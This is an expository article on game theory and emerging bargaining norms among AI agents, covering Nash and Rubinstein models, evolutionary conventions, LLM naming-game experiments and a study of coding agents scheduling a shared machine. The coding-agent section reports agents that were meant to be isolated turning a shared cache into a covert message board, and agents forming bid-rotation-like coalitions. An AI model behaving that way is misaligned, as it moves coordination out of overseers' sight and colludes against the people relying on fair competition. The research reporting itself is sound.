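# How AI agents that bargain repeatedly form norms, and what follows for collusion, exploitation and predictability

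## The bargaining problem and the kinds of agents that learn to bargain

Bargaining is how two or more parties settle the terms of a deal that would benefit all of them when they disagree about which terms are best. Software agents have begun to bargain on behalf of people and firms. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in 2025 for agents that delegate work to one another and negotiate. The protocol fixes the format of the agents' messages but leaves open what they should agree on.

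Suppose a seller will accept as little as 40 for a used machine and a buyer will pay up to 60. Both gain from any price in between. At a price p the buyer gains 60 − p and the seller gains p − 40, so their gains always add up to 20. This total gain over what the parties would have without a deal is the *surplus*. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they make no deal, which here is a gain of zero, since the seller keeps the machine and the buyer keeps the money. A deal is *efficient* if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Every price from 40 to 60 is efficient, because changing the price only moves money between the buyer and the seller. Walking away is inefficient, because both could gain from a sale.

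Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described the two parties as having "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". A *bargaining problem* is a situation with several efficient deals over which the parties have opposed preferences, so efficiency alone gives no reason to prefer a price of 45 to one of 55. Economists long attributed the choice to "bargaining ability" without explaining it further. Nash instead derived a single answer from a few general conditions, which for this sale is a price of 50. His solution is only one of several rival standards of fairness.

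### A game of demands

Without the conversation, a bargaining problem becomes a *demand game*. Two players each name a share, and each gets that share if the two demands fit within the total. Otherwise, both get nothing. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, trace the game to a 1953 paper by Nash and treat it as the essence of bargaining in which both sides can commit themselves to take-it-or-leave-it positions. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, uses a version with a total of 10 and three possible demands. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

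| | Column demands 3 | Column demands 5 | Column demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row demands 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Row demands 5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Row demands 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Suppose Row demands 3 and Column demands 7. Row would like more, but a demand of 5 or 7 would overshoot the total and leave Row with nothing, while Column already has the most that anyone can get. So 3 and 7 is an equilibrium, and the same check works for 5 and 5 and for 7 and 3. These are also the efficient cells, the ones that use up the whole 10. (When both demand 3, either could have asked for 7 at no risk.)

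The even split is obviously appealing, but being an equilibrium cannot explain its appeal, because the lopsided splits are equilibria too. Norms matter because a player's best demand depends on what it expects the other to demand, and the payoffs alone do not determine that expectation. A *convention* is one of several possible equilibria that the parties follow because each expects the others to follow it. A *bargaining norm* is a convention about how to divide a surplus or how to conduct a negotiation.

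Players without a norm can waste much of the total. If each demands 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability 4/7, either demand brings 3 on average, while a demand of 5 brings only about 2.1. Neither player gains by changing, so this is also an equilibrium. But both players demand 7 and get nothing in 16 games out of 49, and together they average 6 per game instead of 10. Binmore and colleagues note that when players can demand any share, every efficient division is an equilibrium, and there are other equilibria in which both demand so much that they reach no deal.

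The prisoner's dilemma differs from the demand game because the players agree on what the cooperative outcome is but have trouble keeping to it. In O'Connor's version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. In the demand game, neither player wants to deviate once both expect 7 and 3, but they may disagree about which division to expect. Two agents who want a deal and would honour it can still get nothing because each had a different deal in mind. Sellers who want high prices can face both problems, since they must find a price that suits them all and then resist undercutting it.

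### Alternating offers

Most negotiators refuse offers and make counter-offers, and under certain assumptions this procedure singles out one division. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. The other player accepts, or refuses and makes the next proposal. Players value a payoff less the later it comes, and each has a *discount factor* d, a number between 0 and 1 giving the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's.

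Suppose both sides have the same d, and let x be the share a proposer can secure. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and secures x, which is worth dx now. The responder will therefore accept dx but nothing less, so the proposer offers dx and keeps 1 − dx. That remainder is the proposer's share, so x = 1 − dx, which gives x = 1/(1 + d). At d = 0.9 the first proposer gets about 0.53 and the responder about 0.47. In the sale, a buyer who opens would offer about 49.5 and a seller who opens would ask for about 50.5, and in either case the other side would accept immediately.

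This derivation assumes that a proposer can get the same share in every round. Ray's *Binding Agreements I* (2006) gives a short proof without this assumption. Let M be the most that a proposer can get in any equilibrium of the required kind, and m the least. No responder can hold out for more than dM, so m is at least 1 − dM. No responder will accept less than dm, so M is at most 1 − dm. Substituting each inequality into the other shows that M and m both equal 1/(1 + d).

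If the discount factors differ, the first proposer gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ belongs to the proposer and d₂ to the responder. A player at 0.9 who opens against a player at 0.8 gets about 0.71, and still gets about 0.64 if the impatient player opens. Patience is bargaining power in this model. (Discounting is also the basis of threats in repeated play.)

The "required kind" of equilibrium is a *subgame-perfect* one, in which each player's strategy remains their best course after every possible sequence of offers, including sequences that never occur in equilibrium. Ray shows that without this requirement, any division is a Nash equilibrium of the alternating-offers game, because both players could always propose that division and refuse anything worse. Subgame perfection rules out all but one of these divisions by excluding empty threats. Suppose a responder with d = 0.9 insists on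 0.60 and receives an offer of 0.55. Holding out would bring 0.60 a round later, which is worth only 0.54 today, so the responder would do better to accept and the threat to refuse is empty.

Less of this carries over to deployed agents than one might hope, because the model assumes that the players know the size of the pie and each other's preferences. A buyer's agent does not know that the seller would take 40. When preferences are hidden, an offer also reveals something about the party that makes it, and theory puts few limits on what the other side may infer from an unexpected offer. Binmore and colleagues describe the resulting set of equilibria as typically enormous. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests negotiating agents with this kind of hidden information. Each agent knows its own reservation price, the worst price it may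 accept, and has to infer the counterpart's price, urgency and stance from its offers and messages.

Their negotiations also end after a fixed number of rounds, whereas Rubinstein's can go on for ever. With fully informed players, a known deadline still leads to a single outcome, but it differs from Rubinstein's because whoever makes the last offer can demand almost everything. With one round, the opener takes the whole pie. At d = 0.9, the opener gets 0.10 of the pie with two rounds and 0.91 with three.

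The cost of delay is another weak point. Binmore and colleagues consider a dollar that the players can divide only into whole cents, with d above 0.99. A round's delay then costs less than a cent, so it makes sense to refuse an offer that is one cent short, and any division can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They judged that people usually count money more finely than they weigh delay. The reverse may well be true of agents that exchange offers within seconds, since an interest rate that matters over a month is negligible between two messages.

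For such an agent, the cost of delay is perhaps more like a fixed fee per message, charged by whoever runs the model. Rubinstein also analysed fixed costs, and found that the player with the lower cost takes the whole pie if it makes the first offer. If the player with the higher cost makes the first offer, it keeps only an amount equal to the other player's cost. When the costs are equal, as they might be for two agents using the same model at the same price, Binmore and colleagues report many equilibria, some of which involve delay before agreement if the costs are small.

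Uniqueness also fails with three players, where any division can be an equilibrium once d exceeds one half. It can fail with two players if they have other dealings with each other. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the parties play a game in every period of disagreement, as a supplier and a customer do if they keep trading at the old terms during talks, and found that several perfect equilibria are possible. Agents that meet repeatedly are often in that position.

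Choosing the disagreement point takes care when either side could trade with someone else. In the alternating-offers model, an outside option affects the price only if it is worth more to its holder than the deal they would have reached without it, and then the holder gets roughly the option's value and no more. If a rival buyer offers the seller 55, the price moves to about 55, but if the rival offers 45, it stays near 50. Treating the offer of 55 as the new disagreement point and splitting what remains would instead give a price of 57.5.

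### Where the learning is stored

Nash assumed bargainers who are highly rational, equal in skill and fully informed about each other's preferences. Real agents fall short of this in different ways. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models from Meta's Llama family in an auction where the best bid is one's true value. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials, while the other did so in 1 of 30, though it tended to come close. Since the rules were the same for both, a forecast has to consider the agent as well as the game, in particular how the agent learned to act and where it stores what it learned.

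The most transparent case is the tabular Q-learner. It is a *reinforcement learner*, a program that learns by trial and error from payoffs, and it keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and action a. The number estimates the total discounted payoff from taking a in s and choosing well afterwards. After each round the agent receives a payoff r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and revises a single entry:

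Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + d · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally tries another at random.

Suppose such an agent plays the demand game with only one situation, α = 0.1, d = 0 and every entry starting at zero, and its partner always demands 7. Ten demands of 3 raise the entry for 3 to about 1.95, while every trial of 5 or 7 earns nothing. If the partner later lowers its demand to 5, the agent will not switch immediately. Once the entry for 3 is close to its ceiling of 3, the agent needs nine successful trials of 5 before the entry for 5 is higher. The partner also has no reason to lower its demand as long as 7 keeps succeeding. If the partner is also a Q-learner, their convention is stored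 in two small tables that anyone can read.

Tables become unworkable when there are many situations. A *neural policy* replaces the table with a network whose weights turn an observation, such as the offers so far, into probabilities for each action. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high payoffs become more likely. Because the learning is spread over all the weights, the network can respond to offers it has never seen, and practice against one partner may change how it treats others. Zhang and colleagues recount that early neural negotiators learned strategy and wording together in one system. Later designs separated choosing an offer from phrasing it.

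A large language model (LLM) is also a neural network that developers first train to continue text. An *in-context agent* is a language model that adapts only through the history in its prompt, with its weights fixed. If the prompt records that the last three partners demanded 7, the model may well demand 3. Without those lines, it has only the bargaining tendencies already in its weights.

LLM agents usually reach agreement, but they are less reliable at reaching a good one. Zhang and colleagues put 13 LLM agents through 1,800 simulated negotiations each. The leading models closed nearly every feasible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they won. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values, so giving each agent its preferred good creates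 400 in joint value, while splitting both goods evenly creates 300. Between 90 and 100 per cent of the negotiations succeeded, depending on the model and the rules, but the successful ones averaged only 0.75 to 0.84 of the possible joint value. Even splits would produce 0.75, although averages cannot prove that the agents split evenly. The study tested only two small models, with 30 trials per condition, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

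The last kind is the language model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from the bargaining or the game itself. The developer lets the model negotiate, scores the outcomes, for instance by the surplus it won, and adjusts its weights accordingly. Most commercial language models have also undergone some reinforcement learning, but largely for other purposes. Because what the model learns from bargaining is stored in its weights, it persists even when the prompt is empty, and every copy of the model has it. The model can also adapt in context, so the norm it learns there may differ from the one in its weights.

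### Self-play and cross-play

An agent's results depend on its partner, so an experiment has to specify which agents bargain with each other. In *self-play*, an agent bargains with copies of itself. In *cross-play*, it bargains with agents that others trained or built separately, which Albayaydh and Zhao regard as the realistic case for an open protocol. When two language models reach a poor result, either may be the cause, so Zhang and colleagues instead test every agent against the same programmed counterpart, whose hidden preferences the evaluators know.

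Self-play can mislead because a program that bargains well with its own copies may fail with other programs. In the demand game, one program might learn both roles by playing itself and settle on demanding 7 as Row and 3 as Column. Another program, trained the same way, might settle on 3 as Row and 7 as Column. Each always divides the full 10 with its own copies. But when the first program plays Row against the second as Column, both demand 7 and get nothing. With the roles reversed, both demand 3, and 4 of the 10 goes to nobody.

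## How a way of splitting becomes a convention

Two bargainers who both expect a split of 7 and 3 will keep to it, and a shared past can lead them to expect it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of such practices in *Convention* (1969). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces his idea, a social convention is a regularity that some group widely observes, but many regularities, such as eating and sleeping, are not conventions.

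Lewis's full definition concerns a situation that recurs in a population. A regularity in how people act there is a convention if the following is true and is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on):

1. Almost everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
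4. Almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, given that almost everyone does.
5. Some incompatible regularity exists for which the same preference would hold if almost everyone followed that one instead.

Driving on the right easily meets the conditions, with driving on the left as the alternative. Now suppose that in some market sellers always demand 7 of the 10 and buyers always demand 3. The first two conditions hold by assumption, and an even split is the alternative. The fourth condition holds less firmly. Sellers want buyers to conform, because a seller gets nothing if a buyer demands 5. But a buyer who demands 3 gets 3 whatever the seller does, so buyers have no reason to care whether sellers conform.

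The third condition is the main obstacle, because buyers and sellers rank the possible splits in opposite orders. Lewis had in mind problems in which people's interests largely coincide. Read strictly, his condition would exclude even the equal split, since it concerns preferences in the whole game. Economists mostly leave the condition out. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2017) defines a convention as a state in which everyone plays the same strict equilibrium, so anyone who changed strategy alone would do worse. A split of 7 and 3 fits this definition if buyers and sellers have separate roles. A buyer may prefer the equal split, but would get nothing by demanding 5 while sellers demand 7.

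### Precedent and error

Neither definition determines which convention a population will reach. *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (Young, 1993) studies that question by modelling agents who know little except what others have demanded before. In each period, one member of each group plays the demand game. Each agent draws a random sample of the other group's recent demands, treats the frequencies in the sample as probabilities, and makes the demand with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability, it errs and demands something else. Both demands then enter the record, and the oldest ones drop out.

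These agents do not plan ahead or reason about each other. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) point out in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* that a more sophisticated agent might gain by anticipating how these agents will reply and responding to that instead.

Without errors, any established convention would last forever. If every demand in the record is 5, every sample contains only 5s, and the best reply is 5. Errors usually have no effect, but an agent that draws enough of them in one sample will change its reply. That reply also goes into the record, where other agents may sample it.

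Suppose agents can demand 3, 5 or 7, and everyone has been demanding 5. If a share p of an agent's sample consists of mistaken demands for 7, demanding 5 brings 5(1 − p) on average, while demanding 3 brings 3 for certain. The agent switches to 3 when 5(1 − p) < 3, or p > 2/5. Now suppose the convention is 7 and 3, and a share p of the low side mistakenly demands 5. An agent on the high side expects 7(1 − p) from demanding 7 and a certain 5 from demanding 5, so it switches to 5 when 7(1 − p) < 5, or p > 2/7. The same comparison gives the threshold for every other kind of error.

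| Convention | Error in the sample | Changed reply | Share of errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | Others demand 7 | Retreat to 3 | More than 2/5 |
| 5 and 5 | Others demand 3 | Raise to 7 | More than 5/7 |
| 7 and 3 | Low side demands 5 | High side lowers to 5 | More than 2/7 |
| 7 and 3 | Low side demands 7 | High side lowers to 3 | More than 4/7 |
| 7 and 3 | High side demands 3 | Low side raises to 7 | More than 3/7 |
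| 7 and 3 | High side demands 5 | Low side raises to 5 | More than 3/5 |

How easily a convention is upset depends on its lowest threshold, which is 2/5 for the equal split and 2/7 for the unequal one. With samples of 24, it takes ten errors to upset the equal split and seven to upset the unequal one. Because the errors have to coincide by chance, each additional one makes an upset much less likely, so if errors are rare the population spends nearly all of its time at the equal split. The unequal split is easier to upset because the side with the larger share loses more from a failed deal and so gives way sooner, not because of any concern for fairness.

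The even split's advantage depends on both sides being equally well informed. Suppose that sellers sample 24 past demands but buyers only 12. Five demands of 7 in a buyer's sample are now enough to make the buyer demand less, which can replace the even split with one that favours sellers. Undoing a split that favours sellers takes at least six errors, whereas four can undo one that favours buyers, so the convention that lasts longest now gives sellers 7. Young's general result is that when demands can vary in small steps, the long-run convention comes close to Nash's solution, with each side's sample size acting as its bargaining power. An agent that could consult a platform's records of past deals would therefore have an advantage over one that remembers only its own, provided that both respond to precedent as Young assumes.

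Counting errors in this way treats all of them as equally likely. Hwang and Rey-Bellet assume instead that agents make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff, and in the demand game Nash's solution again emerges as the long-run convention. If agents experiment only with demands that would benefit them as a new convention, the long-run split is more equal than Nash's. In the 3, 5 and 7 game, the changes of convention that need the fewest errors already come from errors of this kind. Hwang and Rey-Bellet also note the well-known problem that the long-run convention can take a very long time to emerge, especially in large populations. A population may keep a fragile convention for longer than anyone will observe it, so the first convention to form can matter more in practice than the one predicted for the long run.

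### Groups that anyone can recognise

In Young's market, agents know which side each of them is on from their roles. Without roles, a split of 7 and 3 cannot become a general rule, because two agents who meet cannot know which of them should demand 7. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, showed that agents can use a meaningless label in place of a role.

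In one model, agents meet at random and each demands 3, 5 or 7. They remember their recent opponents' demands, for instance the last ten, and usually choose the demand that would do best against them. Some populations settle on demanding 5. Others remain for a long time in a so-called fractious state, switching between 3 and 7 and wasting much of the total. The modellers then gave each agent one of two colours and had agents remember each colour's demands separately. In some runs, every agent of one colour came to demand 7 from the other colour, whose members demanded 3 in return.

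A convention can start by chance. If several blue agents meet reds who demand 7, those blues begin to ask reds for 3. Reds who remember these lower demands learn that demanding 7 succeeds, and when they demand it, they confirm the blues' expectation. Axtell and colleagues stress that such expectations can last a long time even though they arose from purely random events and have no prior justification.

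*Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2018) revisited the model with a different kind of learner and disputed its claim about chance. Each agent keeps a score J for every demand, like the Q-learner described earlier, and does not track what opponents demand. After each meeting, all three scores shrink by a fraction γ, and the agent adds its payoff to the score of the demand it made. It then chooses each demand with a probability proportional to exp(βJ), so a higher β makes it choose its highest-scoring demand more often.

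Weisbuch simulated two groups of 100 agents for 100,000 steps, with γ = 0.05 and β = 2. He always started one group roughly neutral and varied the initial leanings of the other. An unequal norm between the groups was possible, and it was more stable than in the original model, where constant errors eventually upset every norm. But the agents reached it only from starting points that already leaned towards inequality. Unbiased random starts never produced it. The fractious state did not appear either, and Weisbuch suspects that the original model's constant error rate had caused it. He concludes that such learning preserves and reinforces discrimination that began in other ways, such as through war or invasion.

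His model has another stable outcome, which Lewis's account rules out, in which everyone demands 3. He scales the total to 1, so a demand of 3 counts as 0.3, and each agent's score for it settles at 0.3/0.05 = 6. Once the other scores have faded to zero, an agent tries another demand only about once in 80,000 turns. Any agent would do better by demanding 7, but the agents explore too little to discover this. Agents that learn from their own payoffs can therefore settle on a habit that is not an equilibrium.

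In both models, learning from the past can keep an unequal norm in place between groups that began as equals in every relevant respect. Chance alone can create such a norm in only one of them, apparently because their learning rules differ. For deployed agents, the developer's name could serve as the group label, and a language model may start with a leaning from its training data.

### Agreeing on a name

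Agents that bargain have to coordinate, but they also want different things. The *naming game* isolates the coordination problem. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a minimal version in which a population has to agree on a word for one object. Every agent starts with an empty list of words. At each step a random pair meets, one as speaker and one as hearer. The speaker picks a word from its list at random, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that word, both delete all their others. If not, the hearer adds it to its list.

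At first the agents invent many words, about one for every two agents. When an exchange fails, the word spreads, and each agent's list of words grows until the lists overlap enough that exchanges often succeed. The population then moves quickly to a single word. The number of meetings needed to agree on one word grows roughly as the 1.5th power of the population's size.

People do much the same. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited participants online and repeatedly paired them to name a pictured face. Each player earned 50 cents if the two names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. Nobody knew how many others were playing. In groups of 24 where anyone could be paired with anyone, everybody was using the same name by about round 22, and groups of 48 and 96 also converged. In groups where each person could be paired with only four others,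 several local names survived, and after 25 rounds pairs matched no more than 75 per cent of the time.

### Language models in the naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the exercise with in-context agents. The standard population had 24 copies of one language model. In each meeting, two agents each chose a letter from a list of ten, which was shuffled each time. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each prompt contained the agent's last five meetings, with both players' choices and the score, but nothing to indicate that the agent belonged to a population. The researchers tested three models from Meta's Llama family and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2023 or 2024.

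Every model's population settled on a single shared letter. This took about 15 rounds for three of the models and longer for Llama 2. Populations of one of the Llama 3 models also converged with up to 200 agents, and with all 26 letters to choose from.

All letters earned the same reward, so each should have become the convention equally often, but some did so far more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, this happened because agents with no history preferred A. When they could choose only Q or M, agents with no history chose the two about equally often. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 such trials, yet all 40 of its populations ended up using M.

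The bias arises from how agents respond after meeting both options. If a Llama 3.1 agent plays M and meets Q, then switches to Q and meets M, it returns to M with probability 0.85. After the same history with M and Q swapped, it returns to Q with probability only 0.45. By the third meeting the population therefore leans slightly towards M, so agents meet M more often, which strengthens the lean. Only agents without a history lack the bias, so the usual test with a blank prompt would miss it. A test that gave single agents invented histories could find it.

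Ashery and colleagues then started populations in complete agreement on one letter and added agents that always chose the other, to find the smallest committed group that could convert everyone else.

| Model | Populations that settled on M, of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
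| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from zero, in Llama 3.1 populations that abandoned the letter Q on their own, to two-thirds of the population. Experiments with people have put the figure at about a quarter. A committed group resembles an endless run of errors in Young's model that all favor the same convention. If two letters are equally good, a best-replying agent switches after seeing the new one in three of its last five meetings. Even when the committed group is small, some agents will by chance meet it that often, and each agent that switches makes others more likely to follow.

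Claude may have no collective bias between Q and M, since a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as its 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. The thresholds come from ten runs each, except for Llama 3, which had only three runs and a shorter memory. Every population consisted of copies of a single model.

A larger limit on applying these experiments to bargaining is that both players always received the same payoff, so no agent had a reason to care whether the group settled on M or Q. The experiments show that language models can coordinate on an arbitrary practice and that a few stubborn agents can sometimes change it. They do not show how agents choose between a 7-3 split and a 3-7 split, where a committed minority would also have its own share at stake.

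### Coding agents that compete for computer time

Agents that share a computer have opposed interests, because only one of them can go first. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, meant to work in isolation, turned a shared software cache into a message board. They invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed each other to keep earlier commitments. Accounts written after an incident cannot establish what caused such practices to form, so the researchers built a controlled setting.

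In each SCARCE experiment, five agents work on separate programming tasks, each recreating a program from only the finished version and its documentation. They can inspect the program, compile code and run tests only on a single shared machine, which they use one at a time. In the basic setting, every agent has 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits. To get machine time, an agent states which place in the queue it wants, how long it wants the machine, and how much it bids. The agents can then message each other privately before they all vote on a schedule. They are prompted to treat bids as the main criterion, but have no rule for settling the rest. A run lasts for up to four tasks, and notes from one task can carry over to the next.

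To identify norms, Kumar and colleagues gave a language model the negotiation records and literature from economics and game theory, and had it propose categories of behaviour. It produced more than 30, which the researchers checked against the records and cut to 21. Three language models then labelled each round with every category it showed. The researchers count a behaviour as *institutional* if the agents devised the rule themselves and meant it to apply beyond the current round. Reciprocity, standing coalitions and explicit rule-making qualify. Familiar scheduling rules, such as letting the shortest job go first, do not, although they are also norms for dividing something scarce.

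The next table gives the percentage of rounds on one task in which the judges found some of these behaviours. A dash means they found none.

| Model | Shortest job first | Nearest deadline first | First come, first served | Reciprocity | Forming coalitions | Making rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44 | 3 | 6 | 19 | 14 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 30 | 22 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 18 | 3 | 18 | 27 | 5 |
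| GLM-5.2 | 50 | 32 | 6 | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 7 | 15 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 19 | 27 | – | – | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 6 | – | 4 | – | – |

Agents also argued about price in nearly every round, as the prompt encouraged. Among the other norms in the table, shortest job first was the most common for seven of the eight models, while coalitions were slightly more common for GLM-5.3. The obvious appeal of shortest job first is that it reduces the average wait. The personal arrangements appeared almost only in the four newest large models. For example, two agents running on these models might agree to alternate for the rest of a task, and some later gave up a better place to keep such a promise. Kumar and colleagues liken this kind of alternation to bid rotation, in which supposed rivals take turns winning.

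One rule came close to a convention in Lewis's sense. An agent proposed breaking ties by task number, lowest first, saying that everyone could apply this without further discussion. In another exchange, an agent cited the same rule as the established tie-break and used it to place itself third, just ahead of a rival with a higher number. Putting the highest number first would have worked just as well. As with 7 and 3, the rule favours one side, in this case the agent with the lower number, but the others may still prefer it to arguing further.

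Agents needed memory to form the personal arrangements. With memory, GLM-5.3 showed reciprocity in 18 per cent of rounds and coalition-building in 27 per cent. Without it, both fell to zero. More reasoning did not make up for a lack of memory. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna used a wider range of scheduling arguments but still formed no relationships. The effort of haggling also seems to matter. When agents could revise their bids during a negotiation, the share of activity that involved making or citing rules rose from 33 per cent on the first task to 73 per cent on the third. When bids were fixed, it fell from 48 to 37 per cent. The researchers suspect that agents gain little from repeated revision and so come to rely on existing rules to save effort.

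These percentages measure how often a behaviour appeared, not the share of groups that settled on a norm. A round in which one agent appeals to deadlines counts even if no other agent accepts the appeal. The labels also depend on the judgement of language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which was one of the models under study. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the arrangements helped the group as a whole, or whether agents punish those who break them. The arrangements were fragile. Late in a run, reciprocity and loyalty declined as the agents bid against each other. Between the first and last quarters, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits for GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3.

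## When both sides cooperate but disagree about what is fair

Two agents can fail to reach a deal even when each asks only for a fair share, because fairness has several reasonable definitions. Suppose two players divide one unit of computing time. Player 1 gets a share x, which is worth 100x to player 1, and player 2 gets the rest, which is worth 50(1 − x) to player 2. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

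Four rules for choosing a division recur in the bargaining literature, and all of them choose among efficient deals. In the formulas below, v₁ and v₂ are the players' payoffs from a deal, d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point, and m₁ and m₂ are the highest payoffs each could get from any deal.

| Solution | Rule | Player 1's share x | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximise (v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂) | 1/2 | 50, 25 |
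| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Set (v₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) equal to (v₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) | 1/2 | 50, 25 |
| Egalitarian | Maximise the smaller of v₁ − d₁ and v₂ − d₂ | 1/3 | 33.3, 33.3 |
| Utilitarian | Maximise v₁ + v₂ | 1 | 100, 0 |

If x is player 1's share, the Nash product is 5,000x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the most they could get, here 100 for player 1 and 50 for player 2, so x is again 1/2. The egalitarian solution equalises the gains, so 100x = 50(1 − x) and x = 1/3. The utilitarian solution maximises the total, 50 + 50x, which rises with x, so player 1 receives everything.

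Now suppose player 1 insists on its Nash share of 1/2 and player 2 on its egalitarian share of 2/3. The demands add up to 7/6, so the deal fails, as it would in the demand game. Yet both players are cooperative, in that each wants a deal, would leave the other a gain, and can defend its demand with an impartial rule. If they swapped rules, so that each held the one that favours the other, their demands would add up to 5/6 and the deal would go through, with 1/6 unclaimed.

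Choosing a rule is hard because each one lacks some attractive property. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) recounts that Nash's solution is the only one that meets four conditions: efficiency, equal treatment of players in equal positions, independence from the units in which each player's payoff is measured, and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The condition about units matters when nobody can compare one party's gains with another's. If a change of units doubled player 1's payoffs to 200x, the Nash share would still be 1/2, but the egalitarian share would drop to 1/5.

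Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options nobody chose should not change the choice. Suppose player 1 can no longer take more than half of the computing time. The Nash split was already within that limit, so it doesn't change. But the limit lowers player 1's best possible payoff from 100 to 50, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which takes that payoff into account, reduces player 1's share to 1/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore violates independence, but it ensures that no player loses when there is more to share, which the Nash rule does not.

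### When fairness standards conflict

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied how such differences affect learned agents. They call a rule that scores outcomes for both players together a *welfare function*, and they use *normative disagreement* to describe cases where developers have separately trained agents on inconsistent welfare functions. In their setting, two companies each train and deploy an agent without consulting the other company.

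They use versions of the game Bach or Stravinsky, also known as Battle of the Sexes, to distinguish three kinds of problem. In the game, two people want to attend the same concert but may prefer different composers.

| | Pure coordination | Symmetric bargaining | Asymmetric bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| They choose differently | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

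In pure coordination, the players do not care which concert they attend. In the symmetric version they have different preferences, but they can toss a coin that both can see, which is optimal under every impartial welfare function. In the asymmetric version, the best outcome depends on the welfare function. Bach gives the higher total payoff (5 against 4), while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more (2 against 1). Tossing a fair coin gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product of 4.5 is the highest available, so it is the Nash solution.

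Welfare functions still exclude some outcomes. If one concert gave the two players payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial rule would favour the second, because its total is lower, its payoffs are less equal and its worst-off player gets less. An agent that insisted on it would be uncooperative. Normative disagreement is about the outcomes that remain.

### Separately trained agents meet

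Stastny and colleagues trained reinforcement learners, some using tables and others using neural networks, in four repeated games. Two of these, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 for any coin it collects, but the other player loses 2 if the coin was theirs, so players cooperate by collecting only their own coins.

The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. The first is the repeated concert game, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). The second is a new version of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin. Players can take a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and only the player of the matching colour can take a disagreement coin. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total but benefits one player more. Under a standard that gives weight to equality, the other player would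 sometimes be allowed to take a disagreement coin.

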